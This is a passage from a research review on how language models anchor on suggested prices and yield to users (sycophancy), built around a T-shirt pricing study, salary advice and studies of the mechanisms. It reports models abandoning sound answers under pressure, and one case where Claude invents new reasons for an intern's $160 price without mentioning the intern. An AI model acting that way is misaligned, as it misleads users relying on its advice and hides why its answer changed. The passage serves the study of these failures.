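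Direct evidence on prices is limited. *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI* used a pricing scenario and reports an index of about 0.13 for GPT-4o and 0.06 for GPT-4.5, both now old models. If those figures applied to the salary case, valuations given after random numbers of $90,000 and $150,000 would differ by about $7,900 for GPT-4o and $3,400 for GPT-4.5. The other models in the test gave the same price every time, whatever the anchor, which protects a user from stray numbers but doesn't make the price correct.

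Chat assistants do not normally show the probabilities behind an answer, but a candidate could roughly gauge the model's certainty by asking for a valuation in several fresh sessions without mentioning the offer. If the answers range from $105,000 to $135,000, an anchor could shift them more than if they all fall within $2,000 of each other. None of these studies tested this method, and the spread of repeated answers is only a proxy for the certainty that Owusu and Feldman measured.

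Ignoring a random number is also easier than giving a real offer the right weight. In another part of the study by Jhang, the six configurations judged which of two options would be better for someone. Describing one option as a randomly chosen default had little effect in several configurations. Saying that an independent adviser had studied the person's circumstances and recommended the option moved the judgements of all six by more than 5 percentage points. Listening to an independent adviser is sensible, but an employer is not independent, and a model that ignores a number from a slot machine may still give the employer's $95,000 offer too much weight.

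## A suggested price put to a model acting as adviser

People who ask for advice on a price often mention a number someone else has proposed. The closest test of how a model handles such numbers is Cohen and Hage-Youssef's *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations*, which collected more than 350,000 recommended prices for a single T-shirt from two models, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini. The study appeared in July 2026, according to *Confirmation bias in LLM pricing recommendations* (2026), an article from CRA, a consultancy Cohen is affiliated with.

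### The T-shirt

Each model played a senior pricing strategist and recommended a launch price for a premium everyday T-shirt. According to the brief, the shirt cost $12 to make, or $8 in batches of more than 3,000. The company wanted a gross margin of at least 50% to 60% and expected to spend $25 to $40 on advertising for each new customer. Competitors charged $10 to $35 for fast-fashion basics, $40 to $95 for premium ones and $100 to $180 for luxury ones. The brief placed this shirt in the premium group.

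Without a suggested price, Claude's baseline average over 1,000 runs was $63.71 and GPT's was $56.97, with standard deviations of about $5. Both are sensible premium prices, but they differ by almost $7, so Cohen and Hage-Youssef set most of the suggested prices separately for each model. These were about 20% and 55% above and below the model's median answer ($65 for Claude, $58 for GPT). Both models also received suggestions of $10 (less than the shirt costs to make), $160 and $1,000.

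The suggested price appeared in one sentence, such as "My direct manager suggested $52 to be the right price." The source could also be an intern, a colleague, an external consulting firm, McKinsey, an unnamed "previous analysis" or another language model. Each combination of price and source was run 300 times.

### When the suggestion comes first

In the first design, the suggested price came after the brief and before the model had given any price. The table averages the results over the seven sources. "Share of the way" is the shift divided by the distance from the baseline to the suggested price.

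| Suggested to Claude | Claude's shift | Share of the way | Suggested to GPT | GPT's shift | Share of the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | −$0.91 | 2% | $10 | −$5.26 | 11% |
| $30 | −$4.35 | 13% | $26 | −$8.30 | 27% |
| $52 | −$5.38 | 46% | $47 | −$4.51 | 45% |
| $65 | +$0.49 | 38% | $58 | +$3.55 | past it |
| $78 | +$6.41 | 45% | $70 | +$11.42 | 88% |
| $100 | +$5.40 | 15% | $90 | +$17.76 | 54% |
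| $160 | +$5.20 | 5% | $160 | +$12.74 | 12% |
| $1,000 | +$0.48 | under 1% | $1,000 | +$5.55 | under 1% |

Cohen and Hage-Youssef do not calculate an anchoring index, but one follows from their average shifts for the suggestions 20% below and above the median:

Claude: (6.41 + 5.38) ÷ (78 − 52) = 0.45

GPT: (11.42 + 4.51) ÷ (70 − 47) = 0.69

Claude's index is close to that of the estate agents who valued a real house, and GPT's is much higher. Both indices depend heavily on the choice of anchors. With anchors 55% below and above the median, the index falls to 0.14 for Claude and 0.41 for GPT, and with anchors of $10 and $160 it is 0.04 and 0.12. A low index can therefore mean either that a model resists anchors or that the researchers chose implausible ones.

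Both models gave less weight to suggested prices that were harder to defend, moving a smaller share of the way toward them. This is reasonable, because an absurd suggestion is a sign of a careless source. Claude practically ignored suggestions of $10 and $1,000. GPT discounted them too, but a suggestion of $1,000 for a T-shirt still raised its average price by $5.55, to $62.52.

GPT seems much easier to push up than down, apparently in part because receiving a suggestion raised its prices regardless of the number. When somebody suggested $58, GPT's usual answer, its average price rose to $60.52. Measured from $60.52 instead of the baseline, the $70 suggestion raised the price by about $7.90 and the $47 suggestion lowered it by about $8.10, so the numbers themselves had almost equal effects in opposite directions.

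The models also differed in how they followed a suggestion. Claude repeated the suggested price exactly in 23.2% of answers when it was $52 and 14.8% when it was $78. GPT did so in only 4.9% of answers for $47 and 7.0% for $70, but 85.2% of its answers to the $70 suggestion were within $2 of it. When the $70 came from McKinsey, only 1% of GPT's answers were exactly $70, but they averaged $68.04 with a standard deviation of 80 cents, so nearly all of them must have been about $68. Counting only exact copies would therefore make GPT look far more independent of the McKinsey suggestion than it was.

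Adoption rates can also overstate a suggestion's influence. With no suggestion, 33% of Claude's answers were already $65 and 59% of GPT's were $58. A model that repeats a suggestion close to its usual price may not be following it.

### Who made the suggestion

The same index can be worked out for each source, again from the suggestions 20% below and above the median:

| Source of the suggestion | Claude | GPT |
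|---|---|---|
| Intern | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| Another language model | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| Colleague | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| External consulting firm | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Manager | 0.47 | 0.78 |
| "A previous analysis" | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| McKinsey | 0.63 | 0.81 |

A suggestion from McKinsey influenced Claude about twice as much as one from an intern. The sources mostly ranked as one would expect with a person, although the unnamed "previous analysis" was surprisingly influential. Neither model had information about who had done that analysis or how. A user who writes "I worked out earlier that it should be $52" might get a similar response, though Cohen and Hage-Youssef did not test the user's own opinion.

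They conclude that the source influenced GPT mainly when the suggestion matched its usual price, and that for suggestions further away, the number mattered more than who proposed it. This holds for the $70 suggestion, which raised GPT's price by roughly $11 whoever made it, but not for the $47 suggestion, which lowered the price by $0.66 when it came from an intern and by $7.60 when it came from McKinsey. Taking the upward and downward suggestions together, the gap between the intern's effect and McKinsey's is about as large for GPT as for Claude.

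When an intern suggested Claude's median price of $65, Claude gave that price in 24% of answers, compared with 33% when there was no suggestion. The same suggestion from McKinsey raised the rate to 68%. When the intern suggested $58 to GPT, the share of answers giving that price fell from 59% to 46%, and GPT's average price rose by $6.07. The models may have treated an intern's figure as one a senior strategist ought to improve on.

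The source of an extreme price made little difference to Claude. Its answer changed by less than $2 when anyone, including McKinsey, suggested $10 or $1,000.

### Vaguer briefs

Cohen and Hage-Youssef repeated part of the experiment with less information in the brief. One version replaced exact figures with ranges, such as a unit cost of $9 to $15. Another left out the target margin and the cost of winning a customer.

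| Brief | Claude's baseline | Claude's index | GPT's baseline | GPT's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | $63.71 | 0.45 | $56.97 | 0.69 |
| Ranges instead of exact figures | $62.09 | 0.49 | $57.18 | 0.75 |
| Margin and customer cost left out | $65.87 | 0.51 | $56.38 | 0.78 |

A suggested price influenced Claude's answers slightly more when the brief left out the margin and customer cost. Claude also repeated the $78 suggestion in 27.2% of answers, up from 14.8% when the brief included those details.

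A model that knows less should rely more on a credible suggestion, so the direction of the change is sensible. The small size of the change is weak evidence of how an adviser behaves when it lacks information, because both of the worse briefs still listed competitors' prices, probably the most useful fact in them. Removing details barely changed the models' baselines or the consistency of their answers, which suggests that the models had not relied on those details much.

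### When the suggestion follows an answer

In the second design, the model first gave a price without seeing a suggestion. The user then asked "Are you sure that this is the right selling price?" and added the suggested price and its source. Cohen and Hage-Youssef used only conversations in which the model's first answer differed from the suggestion. If the model did not switch to the suggested price, the user repeated the challenge up to four more times, in slightly stronger words.

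These are the shares of conversations in which the model adopted the exact price, again combining all seven sources:

| Suggested to Claude | After one challenge | After up to five | Suggested to GPT | After one challenge | After up to five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 0.0% | 13.0% | $10 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| $30 | 83.5% | 99.5% | $26 | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| $52 | 99.6% | 100.0% | $47 | 25.9% | 68.9% |
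| $65 | 99.8% | 100.0% | $58 | 65.6% | 93.1% |
| $78 | 97.5% | 100.0% | $70 | 32.1% | 68.1% |
| $100 | 63.6% | 99.3% | $90 | 0.8% | 10.7% |
| $160 | 12.6% | 83.4% | $160 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| $1,000 | 0.0% | 0.0% | $1,000 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Claude almost always gave up its own price for a plausible alternative. After a single challenge, it adopted the exact price suggested in 97% to 100% of conversations for the three middle prices, compared with 26% to 66% for GPT. It adopted $30 in more than 80% of conversations, although that was less than half of what it had usually just recommended.

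A challenge, in which the price is suggested after the model has committed to its own, moved Claude substantially more than the same suggestion made at the start. Claude's index for the $52 and $78 suggestions rises from 0.45 to 0.99. Cohen and Hage-Youssef write that a challenge has this effect on both models, but for GPT this is true only of exact copying. GPT's average price moved less after a challenge. A suggestion of $70 raised it by $11.42 at the start but by only about $3.85 as a challenge, and a suggestion of $90 raised it by $17.76 at the start but by only about $1.80 as a challenge. GPT's index falls from 0.69 to 0.26. When the suggestion came first, GPT often settled near it or part of the way toward it. After committing to a price, GPT usually kept it but sometimes switched completely to the suggested one.

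Claude also mostly either adopted the suggested price or stayed near the original answer. For $100 and $160, Cohen and Hage-Youssef describe two clusters, one exactly at the suggestion and one near the original answer, with little in between. After one challenge with $160, Claude's average was about $80, but few individual answers were near that price. In the conversations about $100, the answers that did not match the suggestion averaged about $74, roughly $10 above the baseline, so some of them had probably moved part of the way.

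When Claude changed its price, it also changed its reasons. In one conversation it first recommended launching a shirt at $48, which it called a competitive price for a premium basic. After the user replied that an intern had suggested $160, Claude recommended $160 and explained that the cotton, the certification and the guarantee put the shirt in the luxury group, that the gross margin would be 92.5%, and that $48 risked "commoditizing a genuinely differentiated product". The facts about the shirt had not changed, and the new explanation did not mention the intern, so someone who read only the final answer would have taken it for an independent analysis.

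This exchange is an extreme case, although Cohen and Hage-Youssef call it representative. Only 2.5% of conversations in which an intern suggested $160 went this way after one challenge, and a first answer of $48 was unusually low for Claude. They also warn that a model may be just as confident in the revised price as in the first. The models gave a confidence score with every answer, but the paper reports no figures for it.

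Claude resisted $10 far more often than $160, adopting $10 in 13.0% of conversations and $160 in 83.4% after up to five challenges. Cohen and Hage-Youssef treat the two prices as equally indefensible, which is debatable. The company would lose money on every shirt at $10. It would have a hard time selling a premium basic at $160, but the brief lists luxury T-shirts at $100 to $180, which gave Claude some basis for justifying that price. A $30 price also clears the target margin, with $18 of gross profit. Claude seems to have refused prices that broke a clear rule and accepted almost anything else if the user persisted, which is not much protection in a negotiation because a poor price rarely breaks a rule.

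GPT almost never adopted $10, $160 or $1,000, even after five challenges. It adopted moderate prices more often, ending at about 68% for both $47 and $70. If the conversations in which it held out stayed near the baseline, its index would be back to about 0.7, so repeated challenges would have had roughly the same effect as mentioning the number at the start.

The source still mattered for GPT after a challenge. It adopted $70 in 15% of conversations when an intern had suggested it and 67% when McKinsey had. For Claude, the source made almost no difference to plausible prices, because Claude adopted nearly all of them. The source did matter at $100, which Claude adopted in 43% of conversations when the intern had suggested it and 79% when McKinsey had.

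### One shirt and two small models

The averages are very precise because there were so many answers, but they all concern the same shirt. Another 300 runs of the same prompt would not show how the models price a used car or a salary. Cohen and Hage-Youssef call Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini frontier models, but both are the small, cheap models in their families, and both companies have released newer models since. The study shows that some widely available advisers behave this way, but it can't establish how common the behaviour is.

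The price of the shirt also has no single right answer. A price of $70 is not obviously worse than $64, and a suggestion from an experienced consulting firm may carry information, so some movement toward it may be justified. An adviser is easier to judge when the answer is known. BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) describes an experiment in which 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States estimated the number of babies born in the US each day. Half of them first saw the random number 100 and the other half saw 50,000. The median estimate was about 24,000 higher after the larger number among people with no AI help, and about 2,000 higher among people who received advice from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Only 70% of the people in the advice group finished the survey, compared with 94% of those without help, which may have exaggerated the difference. A model can also simply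 supply the true number of births, about 9,900, whereas nobody can look up the right price for a new T-shirt.

The results of the T-shirt experiment show that something went wrong, even though the right price is unknown. Both designs gave the model the same brief, suggested price and source, so a model that weighed this evidence consistently should have reached about the same price whether the suggestion came before or after its first answer. Claude moved 45% of the way to $78 in one design and almost all the way in the other, so at least one of those responses must be wrong. The same is true of GPT's shifts of 88% and roughly 30% for the $70 suggestion.

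The follow-up message in the second design combined a challenge, a source and a number. Cohen and Hage-Youssef never asked "Are you sure?" without a price, or gave the price at that stage without the challenge, so they cannot separate the effect of the user's doubt from that of the price. Their experiment therefore does not establish their claim that a single "Are you sure?" is often enough to make Claude abandon its recommendation.

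Their own results for $1,000, however, suggest that the question alone does not make Claude change its price. The challenge was worded the same way, yet Claude's average after it was still $63.71, whichever source the user named. The question seems to have an effect only when it comes with a number that Claude can justify, and how much it adds to the effect of that number is unknown.

*Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026) uses a design that would help to answer this. It compares a model's answers when there is no earlier user message, a neutral one or a biased one. The difference between the first two shows the effect of having any earlier message, and the difference between the last two shows the effect of the bias in it. The study covered cognitive biases generally, not prices. A biased message raised bias above the starting level in six of eight models, but the presence of a message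 mattered in all eight, and in most of them the biased content partly offset that effect. Without the neutral message, the whole change would have been attributed to the biased content. In the T-shirt experiment, the neutral message could be a follow-up such as "Please check your recommendation and give a final price."

### A smartwatch, and models that did not move

*Anchoring Bias in Generative AI*, the source of the low indices for GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 mentioned earlier, used a similar task in which five models set the launch price of a new smartwatch after seeing either a low or a high number, with 20 runs for each number. The price never changed for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 Beta and Sonar.

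GPT-4o's index of 0.13 can be compared with GPT-5.4 Mini's 0.69 only if the anchors were equally far apart relative to the baseline. In the T-shirt experiment, moving the suggested prices outward was enough to cut GPT-5.4 Mini's index from 0.69 to 0.12. The two experiments also used different kinds of anchor, since the smartwatch numbers were meant to be irrelevant and the T-shirt prices were ones that someone had recommended as right.

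The three constant models may be immune to anchoring, but an anchor could also have affected them without changing their answers. Retail prices cluster on a few popular figures. If a model is very likely to answer $199, for example, an anchor may make $249 somewhat more likely without making it the most likely answer, and 20 runs could still all return $199. Measuring the probabilities behind the answers, as researchers have done with small open models, could detect a shift that can't be seen in the prices alone.

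The T-shirt study also tested a third model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which hardly responded to either the suggested price or its source. Cohen and Hage-Youssef dropped it because its answers were unstable and somewhat incoherent. That may have been the right decision, but it means that the published results cover only the two models whose answers shifted. Across the two studies, four of eight models showed little or no movement toward a number in the prompt, which is a reason not to treat the T-shirt results as typical of all models.

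### Advice on a counteroffer

The job candidate instead says that the employer has offered $95,000 and asks what to counter. Several published experiments have tested something close to this, but none seems to have varied the offer that a user quotes and measured how the recommended counteroffer changes.

Three studies that asked language models for salary advice were looking for discrimination, so they varied facts about the applicant and did not quote a figure from the other side. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) includes questions such as what starting salary to ask for after a job offer from a large technology company in Seattle, but its sample prompts don't give the amount of the offer. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025), five models recommended an initial salary request for jobs in Denver, with 30 answers for each combination of applicant, field and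 seniority. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* (2024) put a similar question to ChatGPT, on behalf of employers as well as applicants.

In the most recent of these experiments, *The Same Email, Signed Differently* (Heierli and de Spindler, 2026), GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite replied to a recruiter who had asked for a salary range. In the British version of the task, the middle of the range averaged about £76,500 for Claude and £85,000 for GPT, a difference of 11% for the same jobs. The differences between male and female names were tiny by comparison. Because the recruiter had not named a figure, these averages are in effect unanchored baselines. An anchoring experiment would need a separate baseline for each model, since an offer of £80,000 would be a high anchor for Claude but a low one for GPT.

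*ACE* (2024), a system that coaches buyers, uses the seller's price and the buyer's target to give feedback on counteroffers. It tells the buyer to open low enough that the target lies near the midpoint between the two offers. If a seller asks $15,000 for a car and the buyer hopes to pay $12,000, the buyer should start at or below $9,000. This is the halfway formula again, and it moves the counteroffer away from the seller's price instead of toward it. But the designers wrote this rule into the system, so it isn't evidence of what a chat model would recommend without it. The user also sets the target, which may already have moved toward the seller's price.

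The adviser in *Choose Your Agent* also responded to live offers from other players, but the experiment did not assign high and low offers to see how the advice changed.

There also seems to be no test of suggested prices on the strongest current models. Jhang tested newer models, but only on factual quantities. Bakshi and colleagues studied investment advice, which is closer to a judgement about price, but the client in their study chose an answer from a questionnaire instead of proposing a figure.

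For now, we can only estimate how an adviser would treat the $95,000 offer by extrapolating from the T-shirt results. The offer is about 21% below the candidate's baseline of $120,000, and both small models moved about 45% of the way toward a price 20% below their median. An adviser that did the same would value the job at about $108,700, or about $118,000 if it allowed for the employer's motive. If the candidate had asked for a valuation first and then brought up the $95,000 with an "Are you sure?", Claude Haiku 4.5 might have lowered its valuation all the way to $95,000.

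That could be too pessimistic. Everyone who suggested a T-shirt price was on the user's side or had no stake, and each suggestion was presented as a claim about the right price. An employer's offer is not a claim about the right salary, and a model may discount it because the employer wants to pay less. On the other hand, the T-shirt brief included a detailed list of competitors' prices that the models could rely on, and few people who ask for salary advice supply anything similar.

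## How anchoring differs from sycophancy

In anchoring, a number shifts a model's answer no matter who supplied it, whereas in sycophancy the model defers to a number only because the user seems to favour it. The two are easy to confuse because users often mention numbers they like. For example, when Claude Haiku 4.5 switched to a suggested T-shirt price, it may have been following the number or agreeing with the person who mentioned it.

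Anchoring and sycophancy have opposite effects when the number conflicts with the user's wishes. Suppose a homeowner wants to sell, hopes for a high valuation, and mentions that a buyer has bid $400,000. Without either influence, the model would have valued the house at $450,000. Anchoring on the bid would lower that valuation, while sycophancy would raise it to match the homeowner's hopes.

### Tests that separate the two

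| What the seller writes | Effect of anchoring | Effect of sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm really hoping it's worth a lot." | None | Higher |
| "A buyer has bid $400,000." | Lower | Unclear |
| "A buyer has bid $400,000, but I'm really hoping it's worth a lot more." | Lower | Higher |
| "I think it's worth $400,000." | Lower | Lower |
| "My neighbour thinks it's worth $400,000." | Lower | Little or none |

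The effect of sycophancy is unclear when the seller mentions only the bid, because a seller who passes on a bid without comment might be inclined to accept it. Adding the seller's hope removes the ambiguity, but the two effects can then cancel out. If the bid lowers the valuation by $20,000 and the hope raises it by $20,000, the model answers $450,000 and appears unaffected by either. A researcher therefore needs to test all four combinations: the bid alone, the hope alone, both, and neither.

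Comparing the seller's opinion with the neighbour's changes only the source of the number. But the seller probably knows more about the house than the neighbour does, so by the updating formula given earlier, the seller's figure may deserve more weight. A larger shift toward it could therefore be sensible updating rather than sycophancy. A random number avoids this problem because it carries no information and is nobody's opinion. Some models shift toward a number from a slot machine, and deference to the user is a poor explanation for that.

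The T-shirt experiment included neither the user's own opinion nor the user's hopes, so it can't show how much of the shift was sycophancy.

### Claims from people other than the user

Much of the research on sycophancy goes back to *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues. They found that both people and the preference models used in place of human raters during training give higher ratings to answers that agree with the user. Training on such ratings can reward agreement even when the user is wrong.

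Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that this account overstates the role of the user's approval. They tested two models from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family and two from Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5) on multiple-choice questions the models could answer correctly. They added a sentence to each question supporting a plausible wrong answer, which they attributed either to the user or to another source, such as a friend, a professor or a textbook.

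The models sometimes followed every kind of source, but they followed credible outside sources far more often than the user, and the user more often than an unqualified third party. When the user backed one wrong answer and a more credible source backed another, models that changed their answer mostly chose the source's. They also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy.

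In another version, the wrong answer came from a lookup tool. Most models followed it nearly as often when the user reported the tool's result as when the tool returned it directly. A seller who writes "the appraiser said $400,000" might therefore shift the model's valuation much more than one who writes "I think $400,000", even though the model has only the seller's word in both cases.

*Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026) found a similar pattern on trivia questions. A note attributing a wrong answer to a "verified source" overturned 45% to 88% of correct answers in seven of eight models. In most models, the note had more effect than a user who claimed to be an expert and gave the same answer. Neither made Gemini 3.1 Pro more likely to give the wrong answer.

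These results are evidence that models don't defer only to users. They don't establish anchoring, because a model that weighs evidence would also follow a textbook more often than a friend. The experiments also couldn't measure how far an estimate moved toward a number, because the answers were options or facts that were either right or wrong.

### When the user will not see the answer

If models agree in order to win the user's approval, they should agree less when the user will never see the answer. Shapira and colleagues told models either that the user would read the answer and might respond, or that only a private grader would see it. The user's wrong belief moved the answers by a similar amount in both cases.

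The models could have ignored the instructions, so the researchers also gave them a choice between two options, one of which earned points only if the user received the response. This choice and a set of comprehension questions tested whether the models understood who would see their answers and could act on that knowledge.

The result is evidence that the model wasn't deliberately seeking the user's approval, but a model could also have learned to agree during training and kept doing so when no one was watching. In both conditions, the model was also told that only factual correctness would affect its score, which may have weakened any attempt to please the user.

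### Wishes

A wish provides a sharper test than a belief. "I think the answer is C" might be weak evidence for C, but "I'd be pleased if you said C" is no evidence at all about a science question. Shapira and colleagues tried both on two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using questions the models had originally answered correctly. They also tested an instruction to avoid sycophancy. The table gives the share of questions on which the model yielded:

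| Model | User states an opinion | User states a wish | Opinion, with instruction | Wish, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.4% | 57.7% | 21.8% | 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.3% | 73.6% | 48.3% | 41.8% |

Wishes affected Llama as much as opinions did, and they affected Qwen more. If these models were only updating on evidence, wishes should have had much less effect than opinions. The instruction also reduced the effect of wishes more than that of opinions, which suggests the two work at least partly in different ways. This fits the usual idea of sycophancy better than it fits the theory Shapira and colleagues propose.

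But the wishes in this experiment named an answer, so the models may have been influenced by the answer itself rather than by the wish. In the house example, a seller who writes "I'd love it to be worth $500,000" gives the model both a wish and an anchor. "I'm really hoping it's worth a lot" expresses a wish without an anchor, but none of the experiments described here used such a wish.

Users' wishes also seem to affect models' answers in financial work. *The Price of Agreement* (Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2026) tested models as agents on financial tasks. Accuracy fell only slightly or modestly when users disputed the correct answer, but most models failed when the prompt included user preferences that contradicted it. A valuation model could similarly keep its estimate when a seller disputes it, but raise it when told that the seller prefers a high figure.

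### Shared components, and the cost of removing them

Shapira and colleagues next asked whether the same parts of a model support both deference to the user and updating on other sources. They looked for weights, the numbers a model learns in training, that contributed to sycophantic answers but mattered little to ordinary ones. They then set 1,000 of these weights, out of the model's billions, to zero. Llama yielded to the user's opinion on 37.5% of questions, down from 57.4%, and its scores on general tests changed little.

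Pruning the weights also made the models less responsive to reliable sources, including when the model was wrong and the source was right. One measure is the change in an answer's log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that it is right divided by the probability that it is wrong. By this measure, pruning Llama reduced the influence of a user's wrong answer by about 35% and that of a reliable source's correct answer by about 53%, so it weakened useful updating more than harmful deference. In Qwen, the reductions were about 42% and 25%.

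The researchers searched for weights that supported updating on reliable sources, without using any examples of sycophancy. About a third of the 1,000 weights they found had also appeared in the original search. When they repeated the original search with new examples, the overlap was 70% to 85%. The original set and the reliable-source set therefore shared many weights but were not identical.

The larger models showed a similar trade-off without any pruning. In a test where half of the suggested answers were correct, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it 78% of the time. Opus looks much less sycophantic, but it also adopted only 27% of the answers from credible sources, while Sonnet adopted 98%. Instructions to resist the user also made models follow reliable sources less. Shapira and colleagues therefore warn that suppressing deference can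 also suppress useful updating. A valuation model that ignores the seller's hopes still needs to take a professional appraisal into account.

Kumar and Chopra found more separation between agreement with a source and agreement with a user. They compared a model's activations with and without each kind of endorsement, then removed the pattern associated with one or the other. In Qwen3.5-27B, removing the source pattern reduced agreement with a wrong source by 69.6 percentage points and with a wrong user by 16.8. Removing the user pattern reduced agreement with a wrong source by 10.8 points and with a wrong user by 41.6. In two other models, removing each pattern also had a larger effect on the matching kind of agreement.

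The two studies used different models and methods, and their results are compatible if the mechanisms overlap only partly. Partial overlap would make it possible to reduce sycophancy with less damage to useful updating, but a model trained not to defer to users could still follow a number attributed to an expert. Neither study tested whether removing these components reduces the effect of a random number, which would directly test whether sycophancy and anchoring share a mechanism.

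### Measuring the user's extra influence

In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) developed two measures that don't require a known right answer. One shows how much a model's answer moves because an opinion belongs to the user. The other shows whether that movement makes the model's probabilities more or less consistent with Bayes' rule.

Suppose a model has to judge whether the house will sell for more than $500,000. It first gives this a 40% chance, and then learns that a similar house nearby has sold for $520,000. It says there would be a 60% chance of seeing such a sale if the seller's house were going to fetch more than $500,000, and a 30% chance otherwise. Bayes' rule then gives

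(0.6 × 0.4) ÷ (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.57

The researcher asks for the model's updated probability in three ways. The prompt contains no opinion, or says that Emma believes the house will sell for more than $500,000, or says "I believe" it will. The answers might be:

| Opinion in the prompt | Probability | Log-odds | Distance from 57% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 0.41 | 3 points |
| Emma's | 65% | 0.62 | 8 points |
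| The user's | 75% | 1.10 | 18 points |

The descriptive measure is the change in log-odds. Adding Emma's opinion raises the log-odds by 0.21, and attributing the same opinion to the user instead raises them by another 0.48. The 0.48 is the sycophantic part, because only the person holding the opinion has changed.

The normative measure is the change in error. The user's opinion raises the error from 3 points to 18. But if the model had answered 40% without the user's opinion and 55% with it, the error would have fallen from 17 points to 2. The model would still have been sycophantic, but its sycophancy would have happened to correct its failure to learn from the nearby sale.

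Atwell and colleagues applied the measures to moral judgements, cultural norms and forecasts of how conversations, including negotiations, would end. When they asked the models directly for a probability, attributing an opinion to the user rather than to a third party raised the log-odds by 0.624 in Llama 3.2 3B, 0.075 in GPT-4o mini and 0.069 in Claude Haiku 4.5. An increase of 0.07 in the log-odds raises the odds by about 7%. Introducing a third party's opinion shifted GPT-4o mini's log-odds by 0.323, so most of its movement did not depend on the opinion being the user's.

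Neither measure perfectly separates sycophancy from rational updating. If users know more than strangers about the matter, their opinions deserve extra weight. The Bayesian benchmark also leaves out the opinion, so a model that sensibly learns from an informed person is marked wrong. The answers are probabilities, but the opinions contain no number to anchor on. To adapt the method to prices, a researcher could attribute the same $400,000 figure to nobody, to Emma and to the user, and measure how the valuation changes.

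### Criticism and confidence

A model's reaction to criticism can look like sycophancy even when the critic isn't the user. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran and colleagues asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city. The models then received advice, supposedly from another language model with a stated accuracy. The researchers recorded the probability the models assigned to each choice before and after the advice, and could also hide a model's first answer from it.

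When the first answer was hidden, opposing advice lowered the confidence of Gemma 3 12B, the study's main model, 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule requires. Supporting advice raised confidence by about 1.1 times the correct amount. Suppose the model is 70% sure of its answer and an adviser with 60% accuracy disagrees. Its confidence should fall to about 61%, so it should keep its answer. A fall 2.58 times as large would lower its confidence to about 46%, and the model would switch answers.

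The model changed its answer after opposing advice in 85.0% of cases when its first answer was hidden, but in only 39.2% when that answer was visible. In a separate experiment that attributed the visible answer to another model, showing the answer no longer made a change less likely. The model therefore seemed to keep an answer because it was its own, and not simply because it was in the prompt.

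Kumaran and colleagues argue that giving too much weight to disagreement is more than simple sycophancy, because a sycophantic model would also give too much weight to agreement. Training models to please people may still have made them sensitive to disagreement from anyone. The adviser chose between two latitudes, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model's estimate would move part of the way toward a suggested latitude.

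The finding makes the T-shirt results harder to interpret. GPT-5.4 Mini's average price moved less after it had given its own price, as expected if it preferred its own answer. But Claude Haiku 4.5 usually switched from its own price to a plausible alternative, so the "Are you sure?" challenge must have outweighed any such preference in Claude.

A model's uncertainty doesn't distinguish anchoring from sycophancy either. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) reports that models gave in to users more often on questions they had originally answered wrongly, perhaps because they were less confident. Owusu and Feldman found that less certain models also shifted more toward a slot machine's number. So a model that follows the seller's $400,000 only when it is unsure of the house's value could be anchored, sycophantic or sensibly using the available evidence.

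### Wrong suggestions and wrong reasons

Suggested answers in probability exercises are closer to numeric anchors. Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, tested eight models, each with and without step-by-step reasoning. In a line added to the exercises, the user gave a wrong answer as their own opinion.

A wrong number alone reduced accuracy by 11% on average, relative to the models' original scores. Adding a flawed justification written for the experiment reduced it by 7%. When the suggestion and its justification came from another model's mistake on the same exercise, accuracy fell by 34%. Reasoning step by step gave no clear protection.

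The user supplied a wrong answer in all three versions, so the number alone can't easily explain the 34%. A convincing argument seems to account for much of it. But no version presented the same numbers as random or as a stranger's opinion, so it's unclear how much of the 11% was anchoring and how much was sycophancy. Accuracy also doesn't capture partial shifts toward the user's suggestion. If the correct probability is 0.33 and the user suggests 0.50, answers of 0.40 and 0.10 both count as wrong, although only 0.40 is a shift toward the suggestion.

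The point at which a model's answer shifts may also help distinguish anchoring from sycophancy. Duszenko (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, studied four small reasoning models on science questions. The "anchors" in the title are sentences in the model's reasoning that commit it to the user's wrong answer, not numbers seen beforehand. To find them, Duszenko restarted the reasoning 20 times just before each sentence and 20 times just after it. A sentence counted as an anchor if the share of correct answers was at least 50 percentage points lower in the restarts after it than in those before it.

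In one case, a user mentioned that a tsunami had destroyed their grandmother's village, then asked what happens at the boundaries of tectonic plates. The user suggested tidal waves and sedimentation, but the correct answer was earthquakes and volcanoes. The model at first favoured the correct answer, but after mentioning the tsunami in its fifth sentence, it favoured the user's answer.

In the model Duszenko examined most closely, 87% of the sycophantic answers contained at least one such sentence, typically 5% to 15% of the way through the reasoning. Only 13% of the correct answers contained a sentence equally important to getting the answer right. The word "user" appeared ten times as often in sentences that led to agreement as in those that led to the correct answer.

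One would expect sycophancy to produce sentences about the user. An anchored valuation might instead start from $400,000 and adjust it for the size of the garden without mentioning the seller's feelings. This evidence is only suggestive, particularly because Duszenko designed the conversations to create emotional pressure after finding that simply adding a wrong suggestion did not reliably produce agreement.

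### What developers ask for and measure

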